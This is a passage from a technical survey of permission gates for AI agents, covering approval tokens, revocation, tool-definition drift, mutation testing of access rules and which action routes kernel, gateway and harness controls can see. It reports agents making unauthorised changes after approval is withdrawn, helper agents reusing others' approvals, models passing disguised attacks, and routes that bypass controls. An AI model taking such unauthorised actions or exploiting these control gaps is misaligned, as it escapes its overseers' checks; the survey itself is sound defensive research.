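To test whether an instruction to the model could replace these mechanisms, Jing gave Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra a prompt that required approval before any dangerous action, and had each model judge 150 of the cases five times. By majority vote across the five answers, the models let through 89.8%, 94.9% and 100% of the disguised attacks, respectively. All five answers agreed in only 49% to 71% of cases, even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to make answers most repeatable.

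These percentages overstate the models' failure in one respect. Jing counted a decision to ask a person as permission, because an agent working alone might approve its own request. A model that followed the prompt and asked was therefore scored as letting the attack through. Jing scored the gate the same way, and both would block more attacks if an attentive person answered. Jing also tested the models on a smaller sample of cases, so the comparison with the gate is only approximate.

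The Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes security guidance, rules this approach out. Jing reports that control C9.5.3 of OWASP's Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS) requires application logic or a policy engine, never the model, to enforce access decisions. More generally, OWASP advises developers to deny access by default and validate permissions on every request, according to RAND's *Access Controls*.

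*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) has a model answer five multiple-choice questions about each tool call, such as whether its arguments fit the user's request, and uses fixed rules to turn the answers into a decision. It reports 31% more consistent decisions than when a model decides directly. The fixed rules keep the final decision outside the model, as OWASP requires, but a wrong answer to one of the questions can still produce a wrong decision.

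Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents notice on their own that they no longer have permission to act. Five models were instructed to make a change only if its approval and the conditions it depended on still held. Partway through each task, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. The table shows how many runs ended with an unauthorised change.

| Model | No signal | Told of the change | Could look up the status |
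|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider's security filter blocked some requests. In 22 of the 36 runs without a signal, no tool could have revealed the change, so those runs are weak evidence of how careful the models were. In the other 14, rereading the data would have revealed it, but GPT-5.6 Sol still made the unauthorised change in 8 of them. The three stronger models nearly always stopped when told, but only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly checked without being told. A service that checked the approval at write time blocked every unauthorised change, whichever model requested it.

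Ordinary tests of an agent's work can miss actions taken after permission is withdrawn. On three customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench, Santos-Grueiro withdrew permission just before the first change to the customer's account. Four of the models made the change anyway in every run, and the benchmark's official scorer gave them full marks because it checks only the final database.

### When single use is not enough

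Jing's replay tests used the same approval twice. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) study a repeated action that a single-use rule does not stop. A user confirms one $500 transfer, and the gate issues a single-use token for it. The transfer succeeds, but the reply gets lost. The agent asks again, the gate issues a new token, and the user pays twice, even though each token was used only once.

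Xu and colleagues ran 10,152 trials with three families of models to see how often agents repeat a request. The agents made an equivalent request again in 39.8% of the trials. The rate was 58% after a lost reply, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent. The trials covered only uncertain outcomes, so these rates do not apply to ordinary runs.

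Their remedy is a lasting record of the action and of the user's confirmation, separate from any token. A second request retrieves the existing record instead of creating a new permission. Before acting, the executor marks the record as "prepared" and sends the receiving service a fixed key. If the reply is lost, the executor tries again with the same key, and the service returns the first result instead of paying again. This prevented every duplicate in their tests, but only with services that recognise such keys. The remedy also relied on correct tool descriptions. When Xu and colleagues deliberately labelled tools that change things as read-only, 9,302 of 9,584 security cases became unsafe.

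A stricter rule uses up the approval even when the action fails. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions, includes a proof that a permit for one exact call leads to at most one attempt. This prevents duplicate actions without help from the receiving service, but the user must approve the action again whenever a tool fails.

### Standing approvals and their withdrawal

People often choose "always allow" to avoid being asked again. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Consent Outlives Context*, examined eight production coding agents and found that approvals in several of them can outlast the task and session they came from. This finding describes what the programs permit. To count the stale approvals on a particular machine, its administrator could compare the stored approvals with the log of those the agent has used.

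Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, tested a token that ties an approval to a particular person, agent, session, tool, set of arguments, scope and expiry time. The experiments used Claude Code on harmless tasks, with no attempt to mislead it. Without the token, a helper agent acted on the main agent's approval in 18 of 19 runs. Replays of the recorded runs showed that the token would have prevented both this and the use of an approval in a different session. The token made no significant difference when an approved command set off further actions that the approval did not mention, because everything recorded in the token was still correct.

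Wang defined an approval as applying to only one agent and one session, a rule that Claude Code's settings do not fully specify. The results therefore measure how much Claude Code's behaviour differs from Wang's stricter policy. They come from about 20 runs of each kind, in environments that Wang built to expose these differences.

*Lingering Authority* (2026) proposes permissions that end with the subtask that needed them. In its example, an agent adds a timeout setting to a program and starts with access to one source file and its test. When the change extends to a second file, the gate grants access to that file, then withdraws it once the agent has finished there. It never grants a request for unrelated packaging notes.

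Some calls may already be under way when a permission ends. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) explains that such a call needs either a fixed place in the order of events or a new check at the moment it takes effect. Xu and colleagues use their shared record to fix the order. An action continues if it reaches the record before the withdrawal does, and otherwise it cannot start. They ran 28,200 races between withdrawals and actions and found no violation. Many harnesses do less than this. For example, Santos-Grueiro reports that LangChain's approval feature and the OpenHands developer kit, two frameworks for building agents, run approved calls without reading the approval again.

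### Tools and scripts that change after approval

Many agents get their tools from outside servers through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The server defines each tool and the arguments it accepts, and can change that definition in a later release. *ETDI* (2025) points out that once a user has approved a tool, the agent's program usually does not recheck the definition before each call. The paper proposes signed definitions with version numbers, so that a change triggers a new request for approval.

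In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) measured how often tool definitions changed across 604 releases of 39 public servers. They found 580 changes that left every old call valid, which developers would normally consider safe. Of these, 412 also allowed something new. At least 76 added or widened an argument that determines what the tool acts on, where it sends data or how it runs. For example, one tool for running commands gained a choice of shell, so a rule written for one shell's syntax no longer determined what could run. Most of the 76 came from a few servers, so the count does not give a rate for MCP as a whole.

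They also examined eight programs that use or scan MCP tools. They could establish the behaviour of six, and none of those requests new approval specifically because a tool's arguments have widened. Their own rule compares the old and new definitions and requires new approval only if the new one might allow more. They tested it on 600 artificial changes small enough for a computer to find the exact answer. An earlier version of the rule missed 27 of the 330 changes that widened a tool's reach. The corrected version missed none, but it required approval unnecessarily for 123 of the 270 changes that did not widen it.

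A tool's behavior can also change while its definition stays the same. *ProbeID* (2026) describes sending the same test calls to tools on 16 servers for 77 days. Seven tools gave different results, although every server reported the same version throughout. Some differences are harmless, such as when a tool reports current conditions. In a separate experiment with deliberately altered tools, a gate that compared their answers with earlier ones reduced corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%.

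Digests can miss changes in a similar way. Joshi lists an unresolved case in which a digest covers a configuration file but not the scripts named in it. The file might tell the harness to run a clean-up script at the end of every session. If someone rewrites the script, the configuration file stays the same and its digest still matches. Adding the named scripts to the digest would catch this, but they may call other programs, so the sandbox has to limit whatever the digest does not cover.

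### Delay and repeated questions

Most of these checks take very little time. Santos-Grueiro's gate took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer per check than a simpler one, and Xu and colleagues' record took 0.92 milliseconds on average. Jing found that lookups slow down as the log grows. With 50,000 lines in the log, finding a recent approval took 164 milliseconds because the program read the whole file. Reading from the end reduced this to 0.83 milliseconds, though finding the oldest approval still took 228 milliseconds. Jing estimates that a few hundred decisions a day would produce a log that long in a month or two.

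The burden of questions to users is harder to reduce. For the servers that Ameur and colleagues studied, asking about every change to a tool's definition or description would have meant 2,004 questions over 21 months, compared with 1,197 for every change to its arguments and 645 under their own rule. Each approach would also have required questions about the 907 new tools. Ameur and colleagues warn that even 645 questions encourage people to approve without reading, and they did not test the rule with users. Joshi suspects, from a single observation, that harmless requests push people towards the most permissive mode. If so, stricter re-checking could leave some users with less protection.

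*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) suggests letting one approval cover all the tool calls that carry out a single decision. The administrator could approve "clear the old logs on these three servers" once, instead of approving every command. But the gate would then have to determine whether each command falls within that decision, which it cannot do with a digest.

Better refusals can also make some questions unnecessary. Of 100 tasks that included an attack, Xu and colleagues' agents completed 9 safely when the system only refused the forbidden action. They completed 37 safely when the refusal included structured feedback, and 55 when they also used the stated reason to make a new plan.

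## Experiments that plant faults in the permission rules

A gate that passes every test may be correct, or its tests may be too weak to expose its faults. Mutation testing can show which by running the tests on a deliberately damaged copy of the gate. If the copy still passes, the tests would also miss the same mistake made by accident. The method works on a gate's code, the rules the gate applies and programs that check those rules.

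### A perfect score for the backups rule

Suppose the administrator's gate has two rules. One permits the agent to delete any file more than 90 days old, and the other forbids it to delete anything in the backups folder. Prohibitions override permissions, and the gate refuses any request that no rule permits. The administrator writes three tests, and the gate passes them all. It blocks the deletion of yesterday's backup, allows the deletion of a 100-day-old log, and blocks the deletion of yesterday's log.

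She then lists mistakes that someone could make in the rules, such as leaving out a rule or mistyping a number. She plants one mistake in a copy of the rules and runs the tests on that copy, which testers call a mutant. If any result changes, the tests have "killed" the mutant. Otherwise, it survives. She starts again from the correct rules for each new mistake.

| Planted fault | Three tests | Four tests |
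|---|---|---|
| Remove the backups rule | survives | killed |
| Change the backups rule from "forbid" to "permit" | killed | killed |
| Stop the backups rule from covering subfolders | survives | killed |
| Let permissions override prohibitions | survives | killed |
| Set the age limit to 9 days, not 90 | survives | survives |
| Remove the permission to delete old files | killed | killed |

The three tests kill only two of the six mutants, or 33%. They would still pass if the backups rule were removed, because yesterday's backup is less than 90 days old and the gate would block its deletion anyway. A fourth test, which tries to delete a 100-day-old backup in a subfolder, raises the score to 83%.

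Finally, she works out why each remaining mutant survived. The wrong age limit survives because no test uses a log between 9 and 90 days old, so she should add one. Some mutants survive for a different reason. If she swapped the order of the two rules, the gate would still make the same decision on every request, and no test could ever kill that mutant. Testers call such a mutant equivalent and leave it out of the score:

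score = killed / (planted − equivalent)

The score estimates c in the earlier formula, the share of faults that a regular test can detect. The estimate is good only if the planted faults resemble accidental ones.

### Martin and Xie's eleven fault types

Programmers have used mutation testing on ordinary software since the 1970s. In 2007, *A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies* (Martin and Xie) adapted it to rules written in XACML, a standard language for access policies. The paper defines eleven types of fault. Eight imitate typing mistakes by making part of a policy apply to every request or to none. The other three change the policy's logic by reversing a rule or changing how the gate resolves conflicts between rules or between whole policies.

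They planted these faults in 11 policies and tried three sets of automatically generated requests. The best set triggered 98.6% of the rules on average but killed only 59% of the mutants. Fifty random requests triggered 88.8% of the rules and killed 47%. So a test can trigger a rule without checking most of what the rule should do, as the test with yesterday's backup did.

The requests killed fewer than 11% of the mutants that changed how the gate resolves conflicts. Martin and Xie suspected that many of these were equivalent, but their tool for finding equivalent mutants did not support all of XACML. They left equivalent mutants in the totals, so their scores may understate how good the tests were.

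### Jing's gate: 61 correct answers, four survivors

*What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) moved the gate from the four-role system to Linux and checked its tests by planting faults in the permission rules. The gate receives a structured description of each action, including the operation, the files it affects and a digest of the program. It gave the right answer in all 61 fixed cases in two separate rounds.

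Jing then planted 50 faults in the gate's code, one at a time, and ran these cases together with the gate's self-test and some additional checks. The tests detected 46 of the faults, or 92%.

Three of the four survivors revealed gaps in the tests. One dropped a program from the gate's list of privileged tools, and no test used that program. Another changed which setting applies when one folder lies inside another, but this didn't change the answer in any test. The third changed how the gate handles links when the agent declares which file it means to act on, and no test declared a file through a link.

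The fourth survived because of the files in the test folder. A command can use a wildcard to match, for example, every file ending in .log. The gate records separately whether a wildcard expanded and whether the command affects several files. The planted fault made the gate ignore the wildcard, but the number of files usually led to the same decision. When Jing deleted one decoy file, the wildcard matched different files and the tests killed the mutant. The score rose from 92% to 94%, although neither the gate nor the tests had changed. Jing had earlier compared two scores without noticing that the files in the test folder differed, and now reports the state of those files with every result.

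The score also depends on what counts as noticing a fault. Jing counted a fault as noticed if it changed any decision or the reason for it, but only 24 of the 50 faults (48%) turned a correct decision in the tests into a wrong one.

The cases written for the Windows version gave a less clear-cut result than the 61 fixed ones. Of the original 313, 216 could run on Linux, and the gate allowed 30 actions that the Windows study expected it to stop. Jing attributed 20 of these to poor translation of the cases. Only the other 10 could be blind spots in the gate, and they arose because the Windows gate protects some files by name while the Linux gate protects them by location. Jing also found and fixed a real fault during this work. When a script contained a syntax error, the gate received an empty list of files and so allowed the script. It now refuses scripts it cannot parse.

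### Right decision, wrong reason

With the backups rule gone, the administrator's gate still blocks the deletion of yesterday's backup, but the reason changes from the file being in the backups folder to there being no rule that permits the deletion. A test that compares reasons as well as decisions would kill this mutant without needing an older backup.

Jing's first round of planted faults compared only decisions, so it missed six faults that changed only the reasons. Jing then added 17 checks on the reasons, which caught five of the six. To make sure the new checks worked, Jing planted two more faults, each of which changed only the wording of a reason. No decision changed, and exactly one of the checks caught each fault.

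Checking the reason for a denial also helps testers recognise a gate that refuses requests because it is broken. The two crashing parts of Jing's Windows gate would pass a test that expected only a denial, but fail one that also expected the denial to cite the right rule. But such tests also fail when someone only rewords a message, so developers have to update them more often.

### Tests that could not fail

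One of the gate's rules compares what the agent says it will do with what its command would do. If the agent declares that it will delete old logs but its command would delete backups, the gate should flag the mismatch. To test this rule, Jing ran a set of cases twice, once with the agent's declarations and once without.

The round with declarations could never fail, because a script had extracted the declared files from the commands themselves. Every declaration matched its command, which left no mismatches for the rule to reject, so the two rounds measured the same thing. Jing discovered this while checking which cases could fairly count towards each result. Writing the declarations independently and including some that do not match fixes the problem. Mutation testing can also expose it, because a round that still passes after someone removes the rule is not testing that rule.

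Planted faults can stop working when the code changes. A mutation tool stores instructions such as "find this line and reverse the condition". After a developer edits the gate, the line may have moved or changed, and the tool may alter something else or nothing at all. It still reports a believable score, but the score can be misleading. No test can detect an edit that changes nothing, so good tests look weak, while any test will detect an edit that breaks the whole program, so weak tests look good.

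Jing guards against this with a digest of the source code the faults were written for. Before planting any faults, the tool recomputes the digest and stops if it differs. Someone must then review the list of faults, which takes time after every edit but prevents a meaningless score.

Other errors came from the test files and the test disk. A formatting character in one table of cases clashed with a character in a command, and the program silently dropped that case. Later, the gate's score on the 61 fixed cases fell to 59, with two false allows, and Jing at first reported a related failure as a defect in the gate. An earlier run had damaged the test disk, and recreating the decoy files had not fully restored it. With the disk restored, the gate again got all 61 right.

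A faulty verification tool can report invalid proofs. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) checked 174 programs that a language model had written to control steel rolling. For 63 of them, the tool reported a proof that a thicker slab never leads the program to choose a smaller reduction in thickness. These proofs were invalid because the tool could not translate part of the code and had used an outdated constant in its place, which never decreases however thick the slab is. After the repair, the tool could not prove this property for any of the 174 programs, and 13 failed random tests of it.

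### A gap in the verifier of TEXT2NGAC

*TEXT2NGAC* (Habib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses several language models to turn written access policies into a graph of permissions and prohibitions. A verifier then compares the graph with the original sentences and looks for contradictions, duplicates and incomplete rules. The paper tests this verifier by planting eight types of fault in graphs from four sets of documents.

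The original verifier caught none of the randomly added permissions. It checked that every sentence had produced a rule, but not that every rule came from a sentence. For the administrator, such a verifier would confirm that the backups rule was present but miss an extra rule allowing the agent to delete everything else. Habib and colleagues changed the verifier to require a source sentence for every permission and prohibition. On the same graphs, it then caught all the added permissions. Overall, the repaired verifier caught 915 of the 918 planted faults.

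The verifier missed three planted faults. All three were in a part of one graph that it had already flagged as wrong, so they did not change its report. Testers should therefore repair known errors before they plant new ones.

The verifier scored 99.7% on eight fault types, but Habib and colleagues had designed each type to trigger one of its checks. For a fairer test, they added four types taken from mistakes their language models had actually made. The verifier caught between 97% and 99% of the faults in three of these types, but only 11 of 120 (9%) in the fourth, where a rule uses a broader category than its source sentence does. For example, a permission to edit a patient's ID number might become a permission to edit the whole patient record. Such a rule passes every check because it has a source sentence and contradicts nothing.

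Detection also varied with the faults' consequences. The verifier caught 593 of 597 faults that blocked legitimate access. Among faults that granted too much access, it caught all 438 that left the graph visibly malformed or unsupported, but only 69 of 183 that produced a plausible rule. An overall average would hide this weakness, which affects the most dangerous faults. A trial check that compared each rule with the words of its source sentence flagged 114 of the 120 overly broad rules, but also sent 2% to 5% of correct rules to a person for review.

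Requiring a source sentence doesn't help if that sentence is malicious. Habib and colleagues inserted 24 hostile sentences into one set of documents, and the system turned 16 of them into the permissions an attacker would want.

### Faults in teams of agents

Some systems divide work among several agents, each with its own tools and restrictions. A customer-service system might have one agent that answers questions and another that changes bookings, with a rule that the first may not touch bookings. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, defined 14 types of fault for such systems:

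- **Handovers between agents:** remove one, redirect it, reverse it or add a false one.
- **Tools:** remove an agent's access to one, connect the agent to the wrong tool, rename the tool or make it return errors.
- **Restrictions:** delete one, turn it into a permission or add one that blocks legitimate work.
- **Agents and instructions:** remove an agent, swap two agents' instructions or erase one agent's instructions.

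The experiments used 1,084 planted faults in ten systems and 29,601 agent runs. Because a language model may act differently each time, each test ran three times and the majority result counted. The experiments compared four sets of tests. One imitated a developer's quick checks, the second was a random 10% sample, and the third tested whether agents could complete ordinary tasks. The fourth, the full set, had a test for every agent, permitted tool, handover and restriction. The table shows the share of faults each set caught, under three definitions of a catch.

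| Tests | Agents or tools used differently | Different outcome or order of steps | Forbidden tool call succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's quick checks | 72% | 73% | 56% |
| Random sample | 49% | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary tasks | 56% | 56% | 50% |
| Full set | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The full set scores 100% because the count includes only faults that at least one of its tests could reveal. The score therefore doesn't measure how many faults all the tests miss. The useful result is how much the smaller sets missed, particularly when a fault let an agent make a forbidden call. Ordinary tasks rarely give an agent a reason to try such a call, but the full set includes 248 tests written to request something forbidden, one for each restriction.

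Kahani and Bagherzadeh emphasise that the smaller sets caught only 19% to 28% of deleted restrictions. In their setup, the tool stayed unavailable after the deletion, which makes this figure less alarming. Turning a restriction into a permission did make the tool available, and the smaller sets caught 49% to 62% of those faults by their effect on the outcome or the steps.

All the agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, an older and fairly weak model that sometimes made forbidden calls without being prompted to. Kahani and Bagherzadeh point out that if the model never made such calls, the smaller sets would catch none of the faults in the last column. Ordinary tasks would therefore test the restrictions even less well with better-behaved agents. The smaller sets were simple imitations of common practice, so a real company's tests could do better or worse.

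### Requests that the gate must allow

In three of the administrator's four tests, the correct result is a refusal. A gate that refused everything would pass those three and fail only the test with the 100-day-old log. That test is a positive control, meaning that a working gate must allow the request. Jing includes positive controls in every set of tests that uses deliberately malformed input, because a broken component that rejects everything would otherwise pass every test.

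*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026, a team led by a different Jing) builds a benchmark on this principle. Each of its 50 scenarios keeps the action the same and changes only the evidence of permission. For instance, a refund is permitted while the agent has authority to issue it and forbidden after someone withdraws that authority. Each scenario has two permitted versions and two forbidden ones, so a gate that always refuses or always allows gets half of them wrong.

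Language models reviewed the requests. When Qwen3.5-9B was the reviewer, none of the 80 forbidden actions in the main test ran under either of two output formats. With one format, 71 of the 80 lawful actions ran, but with the other only 10 did. The results differed because the surrounding program treated replies it could not read as refusals. Under the worse format, unreadable replies stopped 58 of the forbidden actions, and the model correctly refused only 22. A test with only forbidden actions would have given both formats the same score.

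Positive controls also show how many lawful requests an extra check rejects. On a separate set of 1,215 requests, a larger model approved one of 448 forbidden requests and 757 of 767 lawful ones. Adding a second reviewer eliminated the wrong approval but rejected another 171 lawful requests. Jing and colleagues recommend choosing particular lawful requests in advance and checking that each still succeeds after every change to the gate. Checking only the total number approved can miss a change that unblocks some requests while blocking others that used to work.

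The same problem affects written requirements. The best steel-rolling program that Siboni and colleagues found passed every safety check but stalled on 5 of 42 unfamiliar jobs. None of the requirements was for it to keep making progress. Planting faults in the program would not reveal a missing requirement like this one, because the tests only check for what someone thought to require.

### Do planted faults resemble real ones?

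Kahani and Bagherzadeh cite earlier studies of ordinary software in which tests with higher mutation scores also found more real faults. This may not hold for permission rules. When Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy had a language model write rules, it omitted ownership conditions at a rate of 60% and status conditions at 44%, before they added checks for these omissions. Martin and Xie's fault types include removing a rule's entire condition, but none removes one requirement and leaves the others in place. A test that catches the removal of a whole condition could still miss the removal of one requirement. Martin and Xie called for more detailed fault types.

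Choosing faults from records of real mistakes, as Habib and colleagues did, is better than inventing them. Their verifier's score fell to 9% on one type of real mistake, which is good evidence that a high score on invented faults may not carry over to real ones. Jing's 92% has no comparable check, because Jing again worked alone and wrote the faults, the gate and the tests. The surviving mutants are more informative than the percentage because each one identifies a specific missing test.

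### A correct gate that the harness ignores

Even a gate that decides every case correctly protects nothing if the harness never calls it. Jing ran 65 test scripts with the gate switched off and then on. Twenty-five scripts had a forbidden effect on the decoy files with the gate off, but none did with it on, and all eight harmless scripts still ran. The harness also had to send the gate the text of each script, because a request to run a file doesn't show what the file will do.

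When Jing set the harness to block scripts if the gate returned either "ask" or "deny", it blocked all eight harmless scripts and prevented no additional harm. The gate had returned "ask" because of comments and other surrounding text that the test generator had added to the scripts. After Jing removed this text, the stricter setting blocked none of the harmless scripts.

The harness uses the gate only when a switch is on. The switch is off by default so that Jing can repeat earlier measurements. Mutation testing sends its requests directly to the gate, so the score would be 92% whether the switch was on or off.

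## Measurements of which actions a control sees

Even with Jing's switch on, a gate checks only the actions that reach it. The old clean-up program's deletions, for example, bypass it.

The gate's log records only the actions that reach the gate, so it cannot show how many the gate missed. Suppose the agent causes 1,000 deletions in a month and 600 of them reach the gate. The log will hold 600 entries, each with a decision, and would be the same if the other 400 deletions had never happened. To calculate the gate's coverage, the administrator needs the total of 1,000 from another source.

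Like Cedar's theorems, the guarantee in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) covers only the channels that the system inspects. In *Metis*, Yu (2026) argues that a gate should report which routes it inspects. Yu also tested a gate with ten requests spread over five routes for calling a tool, and every decision matched the expected one. But Yu chose the five routes in advance, so the test could not have revealed any others.

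### guardscope's routes and placements

A program normally must go through the kernel to open a file, start another program or use the network, so a sensor in the kernel can record these operations however they were triggered. Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope, which treats a control's log as a set of claims and tests them against events recorded by Tracee, a kernel sensor.

Before any test run, guardscope predicts coverage from the control's source code. For each of the 15 routes, it identifies what the control would have to intercept and looks for code that intercepts it. It then rates the route as checkable, not checkable, conditional or uncertain, and cites the files that support the rating.

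The 15 routes include tools that run inside the harness, programs the harness starts, direct network connections, calls to tool servers, work passed to other agents and scheduled jobs. Toyoda and colleagues compiled the list from real harnesses, with two AI models helping to propose and review routes. There is no proof that the list is complete, so a score out of 15 is a share of the listed routes only.

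They then worked out which routes a control should check in each placement. A gateway here is a program that inspects requests passing between the harness and its tool servers. Some placements add a filter that blocks other network traffic without consulting the policy.

| Where the control sits | Routes checked | Routes the filter blocks | Routes that depend on the set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway for tool servers reached over HTTP | 1 | 0 | 3 |
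| The same gateway plus a network filter | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Gateway for all tool servers plus a network filter | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Harness's own permission layer | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Permission layer plus gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Policy engine inside the harness | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 |
| Permission layer plus kernel | 14 | 0 | 1 |

The eighth placement, a harness with no control, checks nothing. The last row of the table is a combination worked out from the other rows. A kernel-level control cannot check a tool that works entirely in the harness's memory, because the tool makes no requests to the kernel. The harness's permission layer does check such tools, which brings the total to 14. The remaining route is a job left with a scheduler. A kernel-level control checks that job only if it later reaches one of the control's hooks, the points in the kernel where the control has attached its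 own code.

Adding a gateway to the permission layer leaves the total at five, because the layer already checks the calls that the gateway receives. The administrator would gain detail, such as the exact content of each request as sent, but no new routes. Five routes avoid every placement below the kernel in the table:

- file and network operations that the harness performs directly
- requests to a helper program on the same machine
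- jobs left with a scheduler
- processes that go on running after the tool call that started them
- requests that a tool server sends back to the harness

No combination of gateways and harness checks covers any of these. Of the other ten routes, the analysis rates two as conditional for a gateway alone but as bypassed for a gateway plus a permission layer. Adding a second control should not stop the first from inspecting anything, so in some set-ups a combination below the kernel may cover slightly more than the table suggests.

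Toyoda and colleagues also sorted existing products by placement, relying mostly on documentation. Gateways were the largest group, and very few products worked in the kernel.

### What the test runs found

To test the predictions, guardscope replays the same 15 actions through a real harness, with no language model involved. Seven are tool calls. The other eight write files, start programs, open network connections directly or read credentials. Guardscope first uses a known-deny probe to confirm that the control is working, then runs the actions and compares the control's log with the kernel's record.

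An action counts as checked if the control logged a decision on it. If the log shows a refusal, guardscope confirms that the kernel's record has no trace of the action. An action that took effect without a decision counts as bypassed. Each such action has its own fixed target, such as a particular file, so testers can find it among the kernel's other events. Two direct connections counted as prevented because the network filter blocked them.

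The runs matched the predictions for every placement below the kernel. A permission layer and a gateway together checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect without any policy decision. Toyoda and colleagues repeated the simplest gateway test on a second, unrelated harness and got the same counts.

Toyoda and colleagues tested ActPlane, which applies an agent's policies inside the kernel. A kernel-level control could check every route in the test, so ActPlane could have checked all 15 actions. It checked only seven, allowing six and stopping one. It missed one direct network action and all seven tool calls.

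ActPlane missed these actions because none of its hooks covered them. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, promise only that "every event delivered to a configured hook is checked". Toyoda and colleagues present 13 routes as the most that the kernel position permits, but a buyer could easily mistake that number for a forecast of what a particular product will do. ActPlane loaded on only one of the three kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues report trying.

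The permission layer with a gateway also scored seven out of 15, but it checked the seven tool calls, while ActPlane checked seven of the other eight actions. Adding the results of their separate runs gives 14 of the 15 actions, although nobody tested the two together. A list of the actions each control checks is therefore more useful than its score for choosing a second control.

The scores also depend on the mix of actions. ActPlane would have scored higher on a test with more file writes and fewer tool calls. The 15 actions used only four of the 15 routes, so the predictions for the other 11, including every one marked as depending on the set-up, come from analysis alone. The kernel result is a reason to treat those predictions with some caution, especially the ones about the kernel.

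guardscope also does not test whether a control applies its policy correctly. Its one verified refusal by ActPlane is too little to show how well ActPlane stops forbidden actions.

### When another program does the work

Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane themselves to see how often a control detects a violation when the agent's tool call looks harmless, a question that guardscope does not answer. They took 38 rules from the instruction files of 15 software projects and had an agent write three violations and two permitted sequences for each rule. In some violations the tool call itself broke the rule, while in others a script or another program broke it later.

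ActPlane detected 77% of the 114 violations. Three controls that inspect only tool calls detected between 34% and 40%. All the systems did about equally well when the tool call itself broke the rule, so the difference came mainly from indirect violations.

This is consistent with guardscope's seven out of 15, because Zheng and colleagues drew their rules only from those that ActPlane's hooks can enforce, while Toyoda and colleagues included tool calls that its hooks do not cover. Most of the violations that ActPlane missed resulted instead from poor translation of the written rule. Detection rose to 95% after a language model rewrote the rules behind the failures, but that figure is optimistic because the model had seen the evidence from those same failures.

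### Seeing more and understanding less

Suppose the company keeps a second copy of its backups with an online storage service. If the agent sends the service a request to delete a file, a gateway can read the request, including the word "delete" and the name of the file. A control in the kernel sees only a connection to the service's address, so it cannot distinguish a deletion from a download. When the clean-up program deletes backups on the server's own disk, the kernel receives the path of every deleted file, but the gateway receives nothing.

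The kernel's record also includes programs unrelated to the agent, and it does not show which tool call caused an event. A control in the kernel has to run on the agent's machine, which makes it harder to deploy than a gateway.

Zheng and colleagues sorted 1,361 policy statements from the instruction files of 64 software projects. A control that sees only kernel events could enforce 45% of them, including some that require it to track earlier events, such as a rule to run the tests before saving a new version. Another 38% require reading the contents of files, and 17% concern matters such as how the agent explains itself. Many of the enforceable statements still need someone to fill in details. For example, the control can't enforce a rule about "the full test suite" until someone specifies the command that runs it.

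*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controls on agents, bars vendors from claiming compliance based on kernel monitoring alone. According to the specification, such monitoring can enforce fixed prohibitions, such as a ban on writing to a certain folder. But the kernel lacks the information needed to decide whether an action fits the user's request.

Two systems try to reduce the trade-off. *AgentLoupe* (2026) reads the messages between the harness and the model before encryption or after decryption, and labels each kernel event with the number of the exchange that led to it. An investigator could then trace the deletion of a backup to a particular model reply. But the system recognises prompts and replies by keywords, so a change in a provider's message format could break the link between events and exchanges.

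*Kairos* (2026) confines the agent to an isolated environment in which every exit leads through the control. The system can apply file changes to a private copy first and release them once the policy allows. Whichever tool the agent uses, coverage then depends on the isolation having no other exit. Testers could look for other exits by comparing the control's log with a kernel record made outside the environment.

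### Gaps that come from the design

Some controls leave certain actions unchecked by design. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier built on a language model replaces most requests for a person's approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier does not review read-only tools or edits to files inside the project folder. Reviewing every edit would slow down routine work, and developers can review edits afterwards through version control. The classifier does review shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, unless one of the user's own rules already allows them.

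*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this boundary by giving Claude Code 128 server-administration tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. Of the agent's 253 actions that changed something, 93 (36.8%) were project edits that the classifier never received. The classifier let through 70.3% of the dangerous actions it did evaluate. When the actions it never received are included, 81.0% of dangerous actions went ahead.

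These two rates show how much of the problem was coverage:

share stopped = share seen × share of those refused

The system stopped 19.0% of the dangerous actions, and the classifier blocked 29.7% of those it checked, so it must have checked about 64% of all dangerous actions. Out of every 100 dangerous actions, roughly 36 never reached the classifier, 45 were checked and allowed, and 19 were checked and blocked. Sending every edit to the classifier would have raised the number blocked to about 30, if it blocked dangerous edits at the same rate as dangerous commands. About 70 would still have gone ahead, so most of the improvement would have to come from better decisions by the classifier.

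Coverage mattered most when the task was to clean up old files, where 92.9% of dangerous actions went ahead because agents often edited files when the expected command was unavailable. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so none of these rates applies to ordinary use. Anthropic reported a miss rate of 17% on 52 real cases. Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since Ji and colleagues published their results in April 2026.

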